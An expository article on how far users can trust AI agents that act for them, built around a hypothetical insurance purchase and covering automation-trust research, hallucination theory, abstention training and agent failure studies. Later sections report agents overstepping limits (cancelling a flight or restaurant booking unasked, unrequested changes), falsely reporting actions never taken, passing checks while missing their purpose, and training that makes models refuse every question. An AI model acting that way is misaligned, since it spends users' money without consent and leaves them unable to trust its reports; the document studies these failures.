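# Trust and evidence when AI agents decide on a user's behalf

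## What it means to trust an agent with a decision

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by searching the web, running code, sending messages, changing files or paying for things. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with some autonomy, using tools when a goal requires them. Autonomy here means how much the agent may do without a person deciding or approving. Users have to decide how much autonomy to give an agent, usually without being able to watch everything it does.

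This has become an ordinary problem for consumers in fields such as insurance. *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes consumers who send agents to collect quotes and compare premiums, and insurers who open their sales channels to those agents on certain conditions. The US home insurer Kin has let ChatGPT obtain quotes for homeowners since October (Recamara, *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents*, 2026).

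In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to find and buy a home insurance policy with flood cover for at most $450 a year. The agent reads three comparison sites and one policy document, concludes that policy B covers flooding, and buys it. It then sends the user a short message saying that policy B includes flood cover and is within budget.

### From advice to action

If the agent had only made a recommendation, the user would have had to judge only whether it was right, and would still have had the money. Once the agent pays, the user also has to judge whether it should have checked with them before buying. The two answers can differ, because Policy B might be exactly as described and the user might still have wanted to see it before paying.

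*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes agents from conversational assistants by whether they invoke other systems and change those systems' state. In the framework's formal description, an agent chooses at each step among tool calls, messages and text. A tool call changes the state of the surrounding world, and the next step starts from that new state. A mistaken recommendation has no effect until somebody follows it, but a mistaken purchase is already in the insurer's records. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, treats reliability as more pressing for agents, because their failures can do harm before anyone can step in.

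Users seem to distinguish between an agent that recommends and one that acts. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks and rate each task on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers classed two of the tasks as moderate stakes. In one, the agent compared three internship offers and recommended the best match; in the other, it wrote and sent an email to a professor. Students' ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting averaged 2.50 for the recommendation and 4.65 for the email, while their trust ratings averaged 3.95 and 3.10. The task with the highest stakes, checking which file to hand in as a graded assignment, received ratings similar to those for the internship recommendation. In that task, the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before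 submitting.

All 20 students identified the missing confirmation step as the risky part of the email task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it went ahead without asking. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused for a review. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to "buy" insurance may still want to review the purchase before the agent completes it.

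The experiment is small, and every student did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw also sends mail without a preview, so the students were partly reacting to one design choice. The email got the lowest success rating of the five tasks (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), so some of the lost trust could be disappointment with the text. Such disappointment explains the demand for approval less well, since all 20 students complained in their written comments about the sending.

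### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The question "Do you trust it?" can be about a feeling, a habit, or the machine. Research on automation separates these, and the standard account is Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*. Lee and See found that earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or being in a vulnerable position. To distinguish these meanings, they borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

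They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's work or letting it act, whatever the person feels.

Trust is one of several things that lead people to rely on an agent. A user whose old policy lapses at midnight may let the agent buy a new one without trusting it much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes this kind of case, in which someone has to rely on a system they do not trust highly. A person may also trust a tool but not use it because setting it up takes more effort than the job. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar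 city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a former insurance broker would probably stop using the shopping agent after one bad pick, while a first-time buyer might not.

An agent's trustworthiness is how competent and reliable it actually is at the task. People find it hard to distinguish this from their own trust in the agent. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of AI systems that display explanations with their outputs, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to look at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each. For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and they struggled to tell the three apart. Their ratings also came no closer to the system's real performance as the cases went by, which is less surprising given that they never saw the correct diagnoses.

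Similarly, a user who buys insurance can own policy B for a year without learning whether it covers flooding. The user finds out by reading the policy or making a claim.

### When trust matches the agent

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, and the two match along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads people to rely on a system beyond what it can do, and points below it represent distrust, which leads them to turn down good help. In one of their examples of overtrust, pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice a fault in the navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For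 distrust they cite paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Work on AI mostly uses the terms overreliance and underreliance. Raees and Papangelis define them for each piece of advice. A person over-relies by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. With an agent, overreliance includes letting it take a bad action, and underreliance includes rechecking all three comparison sites by hand when the agent had read them correctly.

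Besides the average level of trust, Lee and See consider its resolution, meaning how closely trust follows differences in capability. A user who trusts an agent that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. They also consider specificity, which can be functional or temporal. The shopping agent may be excellent at comparing prices but mediocre at reading exclusions, and a user with high functional specificity trusts its price comparison but checks the cover. High temporal specificity means that trust changes as the agent's capability changes, for instance when it moves from a familiar insurer's site to one it handles badly.

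People base such trust on three kinds of information: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its makers built it for. For the insurance agent, these would be its record on earlier purchases, how it got from web pages to policy B, and whether its maker earns a commission from insurers. A good record on prices would do little to settle a worry about commissions. A record can also be hard to observe. Lee and See point out that people can watch information-gathering automation without depending on it, but can observe automation that carries out actions only by letting it act. Users therefore learn little about how the agent handles purchases if they never delegate one. Those who delegate willingly tend to monitor less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

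Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

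People can also trust agents too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found underreliance more common than overreliance, though this varied a lot by context. Users who refuse good work lose its benefits, and that loss is less visible than an accident caused by too much trust. The first item in Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they suggest that a simpler and less capable system may sometimes serve people better than a stronger one they cannot understand well enough to judge.

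A user can have calibrated trust in an agent and still be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right. If the agent gets purchases like this one right nineteen times in twenty, a user who trusts it to exactly that degree is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know whether policy B is a mistake. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour a stricter standard from earlier work, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is only complying with it, even though they will do well on average.

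That standard may be too strict, because checking takes time. Lee and See mention the view that accepting some errors from imperfect automation can be the best policy once the effort of monitoring is taken into account. That seems right for a phone case, but a user buying home insurance has reason to want evidence about that particular purchase, because the agent's average performance is weak grounds for trusting it.

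Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a different objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration presupposes a correct answer, a stable standard for judging it, and a fixed set of goals and options. Their example is a hiker in fog who follows an AI system's correct advice about the shorter path, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and slips and hits their head. The advice was trustworthy, but no one raised the question of whether to wait or turn back instead of taking the shortest path at once. In their account, delegating is a decision about how to decide, and a person can get it wrong even if the delegate makes no mistakes.

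The argument is conceptual and does not show that calibration fails in practice, but it does clarify where calibration applies. It applies to questions such as whether policy B covers flooding, which can be checked in the policy. The agent's error rate cannot settle whether this household should spend its $450 on flood cover, or accept a higher deductible for a lower premium, because that depends on things the user may not have worked out yet.

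### What the insurance purchase leaves open

For the part of a decision that has a right answer, the user needs to know how likely the agent is to get it wrong, whether the user could tell, and how much harm a mistake would do.

An agent could plausibly make a mistake about flood cover. Most property and renters policies in the United States exclude flooding, according to *Answers to Questions About NFIP* (2023), a brochure from FEMA, the federal emergency agency that runs the National Flood Insurance Program. The same policies often cover other kinds of water damage. NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists burst pipes and overflowing bathtubs under homeowners insurance, and the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Flood Insurance FAQs* also include water that pools in a bedroom after a storm sends a tree through the roof. A comparison site could therefore accurately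 list "water damage" for a policy that excludes floods. An agent that mistakes this for flood cover will report it as fluently as if the policy included it, since language models can state false things with confidence.

The user would not notice much either, because the confirmation message and the card charge look the same whether or not the policy covers flooding. The premium may be reassuringly under the limit. To find out, somebody would have to read the policy's exclusions, which is the work the user hoped to hand over.

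The cost of a mistake has little to do with the $450. If a flood comes and the policy excludes it, the user pays for the repairs. NAIC warns that the federal programme and some private flood policies have a 30-day waiting period unless the buyer takes out the policy when purchasing a home. A user who first reads the exclusions when a flood is forecast could therefore be too late to get cover.

A user has to consider these answers together. Users can tolerate frequent errors that are easy to spot and undo, such as a wrong delivery slot. The flood error could matter even if it is rare, because it stays hidden until it is expensive.

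A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "policy B covers flooding". A source is something the agent read that might give a reason to accept the claim. Here, the sources are the three comparison sites and the policy document. An evidence chain is the record that connects what the agent concluded or did to its sources.

In this example, the agent bought policy B because it judged that B met the request. That judgment depends on two claims, that B covers flooding and that it costs no more than $450 a year. The price might come from a quote on a comparison site, and the flood cover from a clause in the policy document. With a record of these links, the user can skip most of what the agent read and check the flood clause directly. If the flood claim rests only on a comparison site's tick beside "water damage", the user can see that too and ring the insurer while there is still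 time to buy another policy.

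## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as saying that policy B covers flooding when it doesn't. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None abstained by declining to answer or asking for more context.

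Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two causes. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. This alone produces errors on facts that follow no pattern. Later training removes many of these errors, but developers compare their models on standard sets of test questions, called benchmarks, and most of these reward guessing.

### From writing text to classifying it

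Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every training text were true. This is hard to prove because some models never err, such as one that always writes "I don't know". But that model does poorly at the goal of pretraining, because its output looks nothing like the training text. The proof therefore has to connect errors with how well a model matches its training text.

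It does this by turning the model into a classifier, a procedure that sorts texts into valid ones and errors. The classifier labels a text valid if the model would write it with high enough probability. The theorem uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- p is the distribution that the training texts come from. It gives errors no probability, since every training text is valid.
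- p̂ is the model's distribution, so p̂(x) is the probability that the model writes text x.
- err is the model's error rate, meaning the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.
- mis is the classifier's error rate. The classifier labels x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|. Half of its test texts come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from E.
- δ is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total that p gives to the same texts.

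Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

When the last two terms are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test, with equal weight on each. If the model writes an error with probability above 1/|E|, the classifier wrongly labels it valid. That error adds 1/(2|E|) to mis but more than 1/|E| to err.

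The classifier also makes mistakes on valid texts at or below the threshold. In the test, these texts have half their training probability, so doubling their contribution to mis gives their total training probability. The model must put about the same total probability, within δ, on all texts at or below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of it, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| together, so the rest must fall on errors.

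Suppose, for example, that a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has probability 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate, mis, is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, err, is 364/365, also about 99.7%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, note that the theorem's factor of two cannot be much larger, because mis can be close to 1/2 while err cannot exceed 1.

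The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often things occur. A model that always writes "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 if that phrase is rare in the training text, and the theorem then sets no minimum for its error rate. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training pushes it towards such improvements.

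The bound is useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Whether policy B covers flooding is a yes-or-no question, so |V|/|E| is at least 1, and the lower bound for a completely uninformed model is zero or less. For questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove separately that a model that cannot distinguish two choices has an error rate of at least 1/2. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", because the "she" or "he" that determines this comes too early in the sentence.

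### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next person's. They show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

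The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a bird survey are of species seen only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Likewise, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates the share missing from it. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* adds the remaining step. Training cannot depend on an answer that the data never contained, so we can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The classifier is then wrong on these answers half the time on average, so doubling its error rate gives the share of missing facts.

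The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms total about 2 percentage points, which lowers the bound from 20% to 18% before δ is subtracted. With a million examples they total about 12 points, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. The bound is close to the best possible, because a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly on the rest has an error rate of about sr.

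The result assumes that correct answers are random and independent of each other, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that questions come up as often as they did in training. Birthdays fit these assumptions better than insurance does, because policies resemble each other and a model can learn that home insurance usually excludes floods. That pattern helps the model with ordinary policies but could mislead it about the unusual one that the user wants.

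Other hallucinations need a different explanation. Models have often invented references, even though pages and catalogues mention most publications several times, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store references less well than a database does. They explain mistakes in counting letters similarly, since models process text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter.

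### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and on average it scores higher if it has any chance of being right.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can put the less reliable one ahead. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got fewer right, 16.0%, but only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most of the rest. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

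A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A guess then earns q − (1 − q)L on average. This is above zero when q(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

q > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

With L = 1, the threshold t is 1/2, so a model that is 60% likely to be right should answer, which earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, and the same model should abstain because answering would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average. If a wrong insurance purchase is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, and asking the user has no downside, the agent should buy without asking only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

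Penalizing errors is an old idea, but test designers have usually done it without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

They tested the proposal on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four frontier models, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it submits the first. Otherwise, it abstains. The table gives results without the check and then with it. In the last two columns, the question stated the rule.

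| Model | Wrong, no rule stated | Right, no rule stated | Right, told to guess | Score, told L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Once the question stated the rule, the check improved every score.

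That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of open rubrics. When the instructions told models to guess, the check picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed, so the gain in that column came from a different procedure. A hidden penalty of L = 1 would also have favoured the original check, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 without any stated rule. Stating the rule did change how models answered, even without the check. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question gave the penalty, and Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question told it to guess.

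However, the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A user who tells an agent to act only when it is 90% sure therefore can't assume it will keep to that threshold.

### What happens inside the model

The theorem applies to pretrained models, but people mostly use models that have been trained further. Kalai and colleagues expect further training to break the calibration that the bound depends on, since a well-behaved model should abstain in some cases where its training text would have given an answer. The theorem therefore does not imply that finished chatbots must hallucinate. The explanation for why they do is based on incentives, and the SimpleQA experiment only partly supports it. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalizes a useful check, but not how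 often developers have dropped such checks for that reason, or whether new scoring rules would lead them to build better models.

The incentive argument also doesn't explain how a model answers one question and abstains on another. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for an explanation inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that don't begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score among those that do. A positive margin indicates the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

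The margin partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was compared, the margin was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. But it still favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or abstains. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and tracked which gates resisted pressure to open or close. A median of 5.2% of components mattered. Those that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision to answer. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold did not eliminate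 mistaken answers.

The researchers then trained a small separate network to decide from these components whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the sign of the margin, and mistaken abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. At least in these models, some hallucinations happen even though the information needed to avoid them is present. Nguyen and colleagues studied only finished models, so they could not tell which stage of training produced which components, including whether the early push comes from pretraining and the late correction from the training that follows. Their work also covers only questions that cannot be answered from the information the model has, and wrong answers to answerable questions may have another cause.

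### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also penalize wrong answers during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable r for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

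After training with r = 0.3, which puts the threshold at 65%, the small model Qwen-3-4B answered 10.3% of medical exam questions wrongly, down from 32.5%. Its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, and it said "I don't know" to 41.0% of the questions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), the trained model scores 37.7 points per hundred questions, while the untrained model scores 38.1 when given "I don't know" as an extra option. If a wrong answer loses three points (L = 3), the trained model scores about 17 and the untrained model with that option about −17. The test had only around 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

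The reward for abstaining is hard to set. With r = −0.5, the threshold for answering is 25%, which is what random guessing achieves on a four-option question, and neither of the two models in the study ever abstained. With r = 0.3, the smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, answered "I don't know" to every question. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. A common training method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, every response may be either wrong or an abstention, so the abstentions score highest and are reinforced. Early in training, the model learns to stop answering, and it doesn't recover.

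Training can also fail in the opposite way, by not teaching a model to abstain at all. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so there were no abstentions to reinforce and the rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues first had to teach it with examples of "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from about 50% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from about 50% to 35%.

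A fixed reward also gives the model the same attitude to risk on every task. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t, the threshold of an open rubric. An agent trained this way could in principle use a low t when comparing phone cases and a high one when buying insurance.

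### Hallucination in late 2026, with and without search

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one that tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy.

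Fable answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on this measure in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable's net score implies that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly and abstains or answers partially on about 9%. So when Fable doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 57% of the time, a share the benchmark calls the hallucination rate. The rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at their best settings, so at most about 4% of all their responses are wrong.

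A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Fable has the highest net score when the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1, but that doesn't make it the best choice for every user. If it answered the same way under a penalty of 9, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than refusing every question. Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

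These questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer them from memory. OpenAI also measured GPT-5.2's factual errors on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying press coverage of the results, gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for the version that reasons before answering, compared with 16.8% for GPT-5. The rate was lower when the model could browse the web.

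Search helps because the model no longer has to remember a fact that may have appeared only once in its training data, or never. The shopping agent can open policy B and read the exclusions, but it has to decide to look. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in 2025 for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none searched the web, and none gave the right title or year.

A search may also fail to find the answer. Two of the three benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues used imitate this by giving the model a passage that doesn't answer the question or removing a document it needs. Every model they tested still favoured answering on a substantial share of these questions. Right-or-wrong scoring also encourages search agents to guess after a failed search, since a guess might earn a point and an abstention cannot. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a training reward for refusal that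 shrinks as the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly grows. In its basic form, refusing earns a higher reward than answering when that chance, after an adjustable scaling, is below one half.

For the insurance agent, the missing document could be an endorsement, a separate page that changes what the policy covers. Policy B might say that flood cover depends on an endorsement that the comparison site doesn't supply. The agent could then find the right policy, read it correctly and still not know whether the user has flood cover. It should ask the insurer or the user before paying, but a model whose training rewarded guesses may guess instead.

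## How errors enter and spread during an agent's run

A run is everything an agent does from receiving a task to stopping, and a trace is the record of it. In the insurance example, the agent reads the user's request, plans a search, visits three comparison sites, opens the policy document, pays and writes its final message. An error at any of these steps can affect everything after it, because the agent builds on what it has already read and written.

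*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 traces from seven kinds of agent, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The traces average 7.6 steps, each consisting of a thought, an action such as a tool call, and an observation of what came back. The tasks had known answers, and the agents gave a plausible wrong answer in 443 runs and a right one in 250. The paper sorts the wrong runs by whether the error began in planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use or interaction with the user.

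They count an error as beginning at the earliest step where a correction would have led to the right answer. Suppose the agent confuses flood cover with water damage cover in step 2, chooses policy B in step 5 and pays in step 8. Choosing a different policy in step 5 would also have prevented the bad purchase, but by this definition the error began in step 2.

### From the request to the payment

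An agent can go wrong before it has looked anything up. The planning category includes subgoals that don't fit the task, such as searching for "water damage" cover when the user asked for flood cover. It also includes invented or misleading facts. In the first step of one *AgentHallu* run, the agent matched the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions. It then passed those regions to a Python program, so the final answer was wrong too. Sometimes the false information comes from the user. If they misremember when their house was built, every quote will depend on the wrong date.

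Retrieval errors include a badly worded search, a source that is itself wrong, and a wrong summary of a source that is right. Summaries are risky during a long run because the agent may go back to its notes instead of the document. If it shortens "covers water damage from burst pipes" to "covers water damage", it can easily take that to include floods at a later step. Reasoning errors can occur even when the agent has read everything correctly. It might multiply a monthly premium of $39 by 12 and get $448, just under the user's limit, when the answer is $468.

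Tool-use errors include skipping a tool the task needs, using an irrelevant one, running conflicting calls at the same time, and giving a tool the wrong input. For example, an insurer's quote form might have a field for the year the roof was last replaced, which the user never mentioned. If the agent guesses 2019, the site returns a quote for a house with a 2019 roof. Nothing in the result indicates a problem, but the insurer might dispute a later claim.

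Other invented inputs fail immediately. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a web agent that is told to click "Submit" on a payment form and tries to do so, although the form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. They call this a hallucination because the agent acts on a false belief about the page. If the agent had known which buttons were there and chosen the wrong one, they would call it a planning error. A better view of the page could prevent the hallucination, but an agent that plans badly can still go wrong with a perfect view.

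Under their definition, whether an agent's belief is true can depend on the current state of its environment, so a belief can become false during a run. The agent might note a price of $440 on the first comparison site, read policy documents, and then pay without noticing that the price has risen to $475. Memory from earlier runs can also be out of date, so an agent that has saved the user's previous address could insure the wrong house.

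### Unrequested actions and false reports

*AgentHallu* judges a run by its answer, so it would miss the error if an agent bought the right policy but also cancelled the user's car insurance. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) catches unrequested changes by running agents in working copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and comparing each service's data before and after the run. The agent fails if it misses a required change or makes any change the task doesn't call for, apart from details such as timestamps. One task asks the agent to find two copies of a file, delete the one in the wrong folder, and tag the other if the text mentions Argentina.

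Nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the 224 tasks. These rates don't show how often the agents overstepped, because an agent could also fail by leaving work unfinished. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Users have reported similar problems with agents that handle real bookings. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes complaints about Instinct, an assistant that takes requests by text and can be connected to users' credit cards. One user wrote on X that he had asked for a flight's cancellation terms and the assistant had cancelled the flight. The article also mentions a man in Los Angeles who faced a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant booking he had not authorised.

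The story of the cancelled flight rests on the user's own account, and without a trace of the assistant's steps it is hard to know what went wrong. The assistant may have misread a question as an instruction. According to Direct Message News, however, it cancelled the flight while trying to display the terms, which would mean it understood the request but used the wrong tool. Requiring confirmation before any cancellation would have stopped the error in either case.

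Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints of this kind. They were studying how agents carried out delegated work, so they excluded complaints that an agent couldn't do a task. A language model found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts and assigned them to 23 categories, which the researchers arranged in seven groups.

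| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action that it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It does work outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking |
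| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It expresses more certainty than it has grounds for |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It passes a check but misses the purpose |

These are shares of complaints, not failure rates. Many of the posts come from programmers, and in a test against human labels the language model found only about two thirds of the failures. Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures fell from 31% to 21%, while the share of termination and resource failures rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that people responded by giving them larger tasks.

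False reports about the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of all failures. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user discovered that it had left one unchanged. In the insurance example, the payment might fail while the agent tells the user that they are covered. The user may read only the agent's message, so a false report can undo the value of everything the agent did correctly.

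The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. At the start, only 36 could describe a specific failure of the kind being studied. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories, and many recognised failures from their own experience. Among those asked about each failure, 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to the user despite contrary evidence, 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without progress, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. How often a failure came up on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

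Participants tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. False reports of actions and serious steps taken without asking were among the kinds rated both severe and hard to notice. These ratings are impressions and don't test whether users catch such errors. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the correlation. People who had never experienced a failure rated it as more severe and, in most comparisons, less noticeable than people who had, so rare failures would tend to be rated both severe and hard to notice.

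After a failure, users most often changed their instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies they described. They tended to restrict permissions when an agent had overstepped, and to check the work by hand when an agent had misreported it.

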